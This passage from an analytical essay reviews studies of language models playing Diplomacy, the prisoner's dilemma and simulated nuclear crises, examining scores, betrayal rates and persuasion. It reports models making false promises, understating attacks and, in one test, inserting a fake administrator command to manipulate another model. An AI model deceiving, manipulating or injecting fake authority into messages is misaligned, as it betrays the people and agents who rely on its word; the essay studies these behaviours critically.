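Lacort and Alfaro went further and argued that the personalities are largely a human projection, with people seeing betrayal where there is only "parameter optimization". They also argued that each model's personality reflects its creators' values, with Claude upholding Anthropic's safety principles and o3 showing the ruthless efficiency of Silicon Valley. These two arguments are in tension, because if people mostly project the personalities onto the models, the creators' values explain little about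 them.

The warning about projection is fair for words like "Machiavellian" and "pacifist", which attribute a character to a model based on a few games. It is much less persuasive about betrayal. Claude reassured Austria and then ordered an army into Trieste, and a reader can confirm this from the messages and the order without any theory of Claude's inner workings.

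## What controlled tests and other games found

In the June games, a model's results depended on its country, its rivals and chance. Duffy and colleagues later removed much of that variation by having each model they tested play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games had three rounds of negotiation per turn and stopped in 1925 if nobody had won. Every model received the baseline prompts.

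This comparison is much fairer, but the contest is different. In June, o3 had to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro and persuade Claude Opus 4 to help. Here it faced six weak opponents, so the results are better evidence of how well a model plays than of how it treats its equals.

### The scores

Duffy and colleagues reduced each game to a single number:

Game score = years survived + supply centers + (final year − year of victory)

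The size of the published scores implies that years count from 1900, so a winner gets 25 points for survival, as does any model that lasts until 1925. If France wins in 1920 with 18 centers, it scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. Only a winner gets the last term. If France survives to 1925 with 12 centers without winning, it scores 25 + 12 = 37. If its rivals eliminate it in 1910, it scores 10.

Any win is therefore worth at least 43 points, and a survivor who doesn't win can get at most 42. These are some of the average scores that Duffy and colleagues gave in August 2025:

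| Model playing France | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |

o3 came first again, but its average is too low for it to have won all 20 games. Its range also overlaps with those of the next five models, so the order among the top six means little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Duffy remembered for mistaking a betrayal for a typo, finished within two points of o3. Perhaps o3's advantage in June was something that only shows against strong opponents.

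The scores also rose with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. General ability therefore seems to explain a fair amount of success at Diplomacy, regardless of a model's tendency to lie.

No Claude model appears in that list of scores. But in a chart in Duffy's August essay for Every, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 ranked highest among models without optimized prompts, while o3 led overall. Sonnet 4 was one of the three Claude models that won nothing in June. The scoring may have helped it, because a peaceful France that survives to 1925 with 14 centers gets 39 points, as many as Maverick averaged. Even so, that result makes it hard to call Sonnet 4 too nice to play the game well.

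### o3 without negotiation

If o3 won mainly by deceiving its rivals, it should lose much of its advantage when the models can't talk to each other. Duffy and colleagues ran a relevant test, though to answer a different question.

Duffy and colleagues noticed that the two top models, o3 and Kimi-K2, had very different reputations. The other powers' ratings of France usually fell as its army grew. In a typical game, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors despite having a large army, while Kimi-K2 fared much worse. The team wondered whether o3's friendships were holding it back, so they had both models play the same games in no-press mode.

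With negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79), and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large 79 percent of the time. Without negotiation, o3 won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), a gap that equally good models would match or exceed only about 2 percent of the time.

o3 scored better relative to this rival in no-press play, where it could not send messages and so could not make false promises. This does not fit well with the view that o3 owed its success to deceit. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, and that no-press play removed those obligations. That is nearly the opposite of Duffy's description in June, in which o3 cultivated allies in order to betray them.

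This explanation is only a hypothesis. Duffy and colleagues report the gap between the models in no-press games, but not each model's score. o3 may have played no better without messages, and Kimi-K2 may have played worse because it could no longer threaten anyone. Checking whether o3 spared its allies would require searching its orders and diaries for attacks it could have made but didn't.

The two leads may not differ. Only one is statistically significant, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the change from 0.65 to 3.1, so chance could easily account for it.

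The safer conclusion is that o3 was good at moving its units. Most models gave more invalid orders as they acquired more units, but Duffy and colleagues found almost no such increase for o3. This skill probably contributed to its wins in June, and it would also have made its betrayals more effective, because breaking an alliance gains little if the orders for the attack are invalid.

Deception may still have decided some June games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to victory when o3 broke up Gemini's alliance with Opus, and good orders alone might not have stopped Gemini. Against Devstral-Small, o3 may have had less need to lie.

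The friendly ratings also do not show that o3 was honest, because a skilled liar would earn them too if Devstral-Small failed to catch the lies.

o3 could also be openly menacing, as when it demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2 for a ceasefire and then moved on Ankara a turn later. The short interval suggests that o3 never meant to stop, although it may have changed its mind once it saw how weak Turkey had become.

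Two years later, o3 offered Turkey another bargain. Signing as Tsar Nicholas, it asked Kimi-K2 to disband a fleet in Syria in exchange for an honorable exit and a promise that it would be "not pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 accepted. o3 could not keep that promise, because the models don't remember one game when they play the next. The four-way tie it offered in June was also something it could not deliver, but this time it may have been playing the part of a magnanimous tsar.

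### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also tried to measure how reliable models were, using two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first identified promises in France's messages and classified them as defense, neutrality, offense or support. If it found several possible promises, it kept the one it was most confident about. The second compared these promises with France's orders in the same turn.

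They did this for eight games with each of four models. The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. The rates varied even more by type of promise:

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
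| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to join an attack or support another power's units. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategic because the models kept promises that required little of them and broke those that limited their freedom.

Mistakes in orders could also explain why models broke more promises of support than of neutrality. Missing support counted as a betrayal even if the model meant to keep its promise but got the order wrong, whereas a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing.

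Support made up 35 percent of Mistral-Small's promises, compared with 8.4 percent of Kimi-K2's. The published figures imply that more than half of the promises Mistral-Small broke were promises of support. Some of these may have been broken deliberately, but a small model that struggles with the notation would produce similar figures.

The figures for defense and neutrality are more informative, because breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes an attack. Here Kimi-K2 looks less trustworthy than Gemini 2.5 Flash, having broken about half of its defensive promises while Flash broke fewer than a fifth. The kinds of promises they made don't explain most of the difference in their overall rates. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Flash and broken each type at its usual rate, it would still have broken about 48 percent.

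Even that is not a lying rate, because the judges did not separate changes of mind from promises that were false from the start.

The judges themselves were only moderately reliable. They agreed 84 percent of the time, but judges who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.5, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68 percent agreement and that the judges' actual agreement was halfway between that and 100 percent.

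The method would also miss the kind of deception o3 became famous for, because the second judge looked only at orders from the same turn. Suppose a model promises an ally peace every turn for ten years and keeps its word until the last turn, when it destroys the ally. The judge would record 19 promises kept and one broken, a betrayal rate of 5 percent.

Duffy and colleagues published no betrayal rate for o3 or any Claude model, so no figures support the June accounts' most memorable contrast, between a treacherous o3 and a faithful Claude.

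### Friendliness and persuasion

Duffy wrote for Every that "Sweet Claude" had "softened with strength", because Opus 4 was the only model whose ratings of other powers did not become more negative as it gained centers. Those ratings don't measure whether Opus also attacked its friends less often as it grew.

Llama 4 Maverick, which Duffy later called one of the biggest schemers, was rather trusting by the same measure. Duffy and colleagues compared the ratings each model gave with the ratings it received. About 40 percent of the time, Maverick rated another power higher than that power rated it. This doesn't rule out scheming, though a good schemer would probably know who disliked it. GPT-4o rated more than 40 percent of its relationships lower than the other side did.

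Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily one model could win over others. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve these relationships, using a method assigned in the prompt. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each method, with R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini taking turns as Turkey.

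Lying and apologizing worked much better than reasoning or appealing to empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 were the best persuaders. This adds to Duffy's descriptions, which mainly praised Gemini's execution and R1's storytelling.

Lies still succeeded only 11 percent of the time by the paper's count. A cruder trick, in which Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, succeeded 31 percent of the time. The recipient, Mistral-Small, had no instructions about such messages.

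The prompt told the models to lie, so the experiment measures their skill at deception, not their inclination to deceive. Success meant only that a power stopped calling Turkey an enemy, even if it moved just one step to "unfriendly", and that power might still have attacked Turkey on the next turn. Mistral-Small was the only target, and a more capable model might be harder to fool or respond better to reason.

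### Other games and later models

Even within Diplomacy, o3's reputation did not carry over to its successor, OpenAI's GPT-5. Duffy told readers of Every that GPT-5 was a "patsy" until more aggressive prompts made it a formidable contender.

OpenAI's models were also the trusting ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of this game for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Language models competed with simple programmed strategies, and successful players increased in number.

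When every round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, defecting was the better strategy. GPT-4o-mini still cooperated 95.7 percent of the time and died out, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2 percent of the time and did well. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most forgiving. This resembles Duffy's description of Claude, but these were small models and they exchanged no messages, so defecting broke no promise.

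In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises in pairs. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and secretly chose an action, so it could lie by announcing one action and choosing another.

In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, after winning none of Duffy's June games. Its milder actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but 60 to 70 percent of its more aggressive actions went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built trust in order to exploit it.

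Claude's deception is fairly clear. It chose its announcement and action together, so a later change of mind cannot explain the gap between them, though random accidents in the game may explain a little of it. It is less certain that Claude planned to build trust, because Payne sorted turns by how aggressive the action was, and attacks that Claude understated naturally end up among the aggressive ones.

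GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight.
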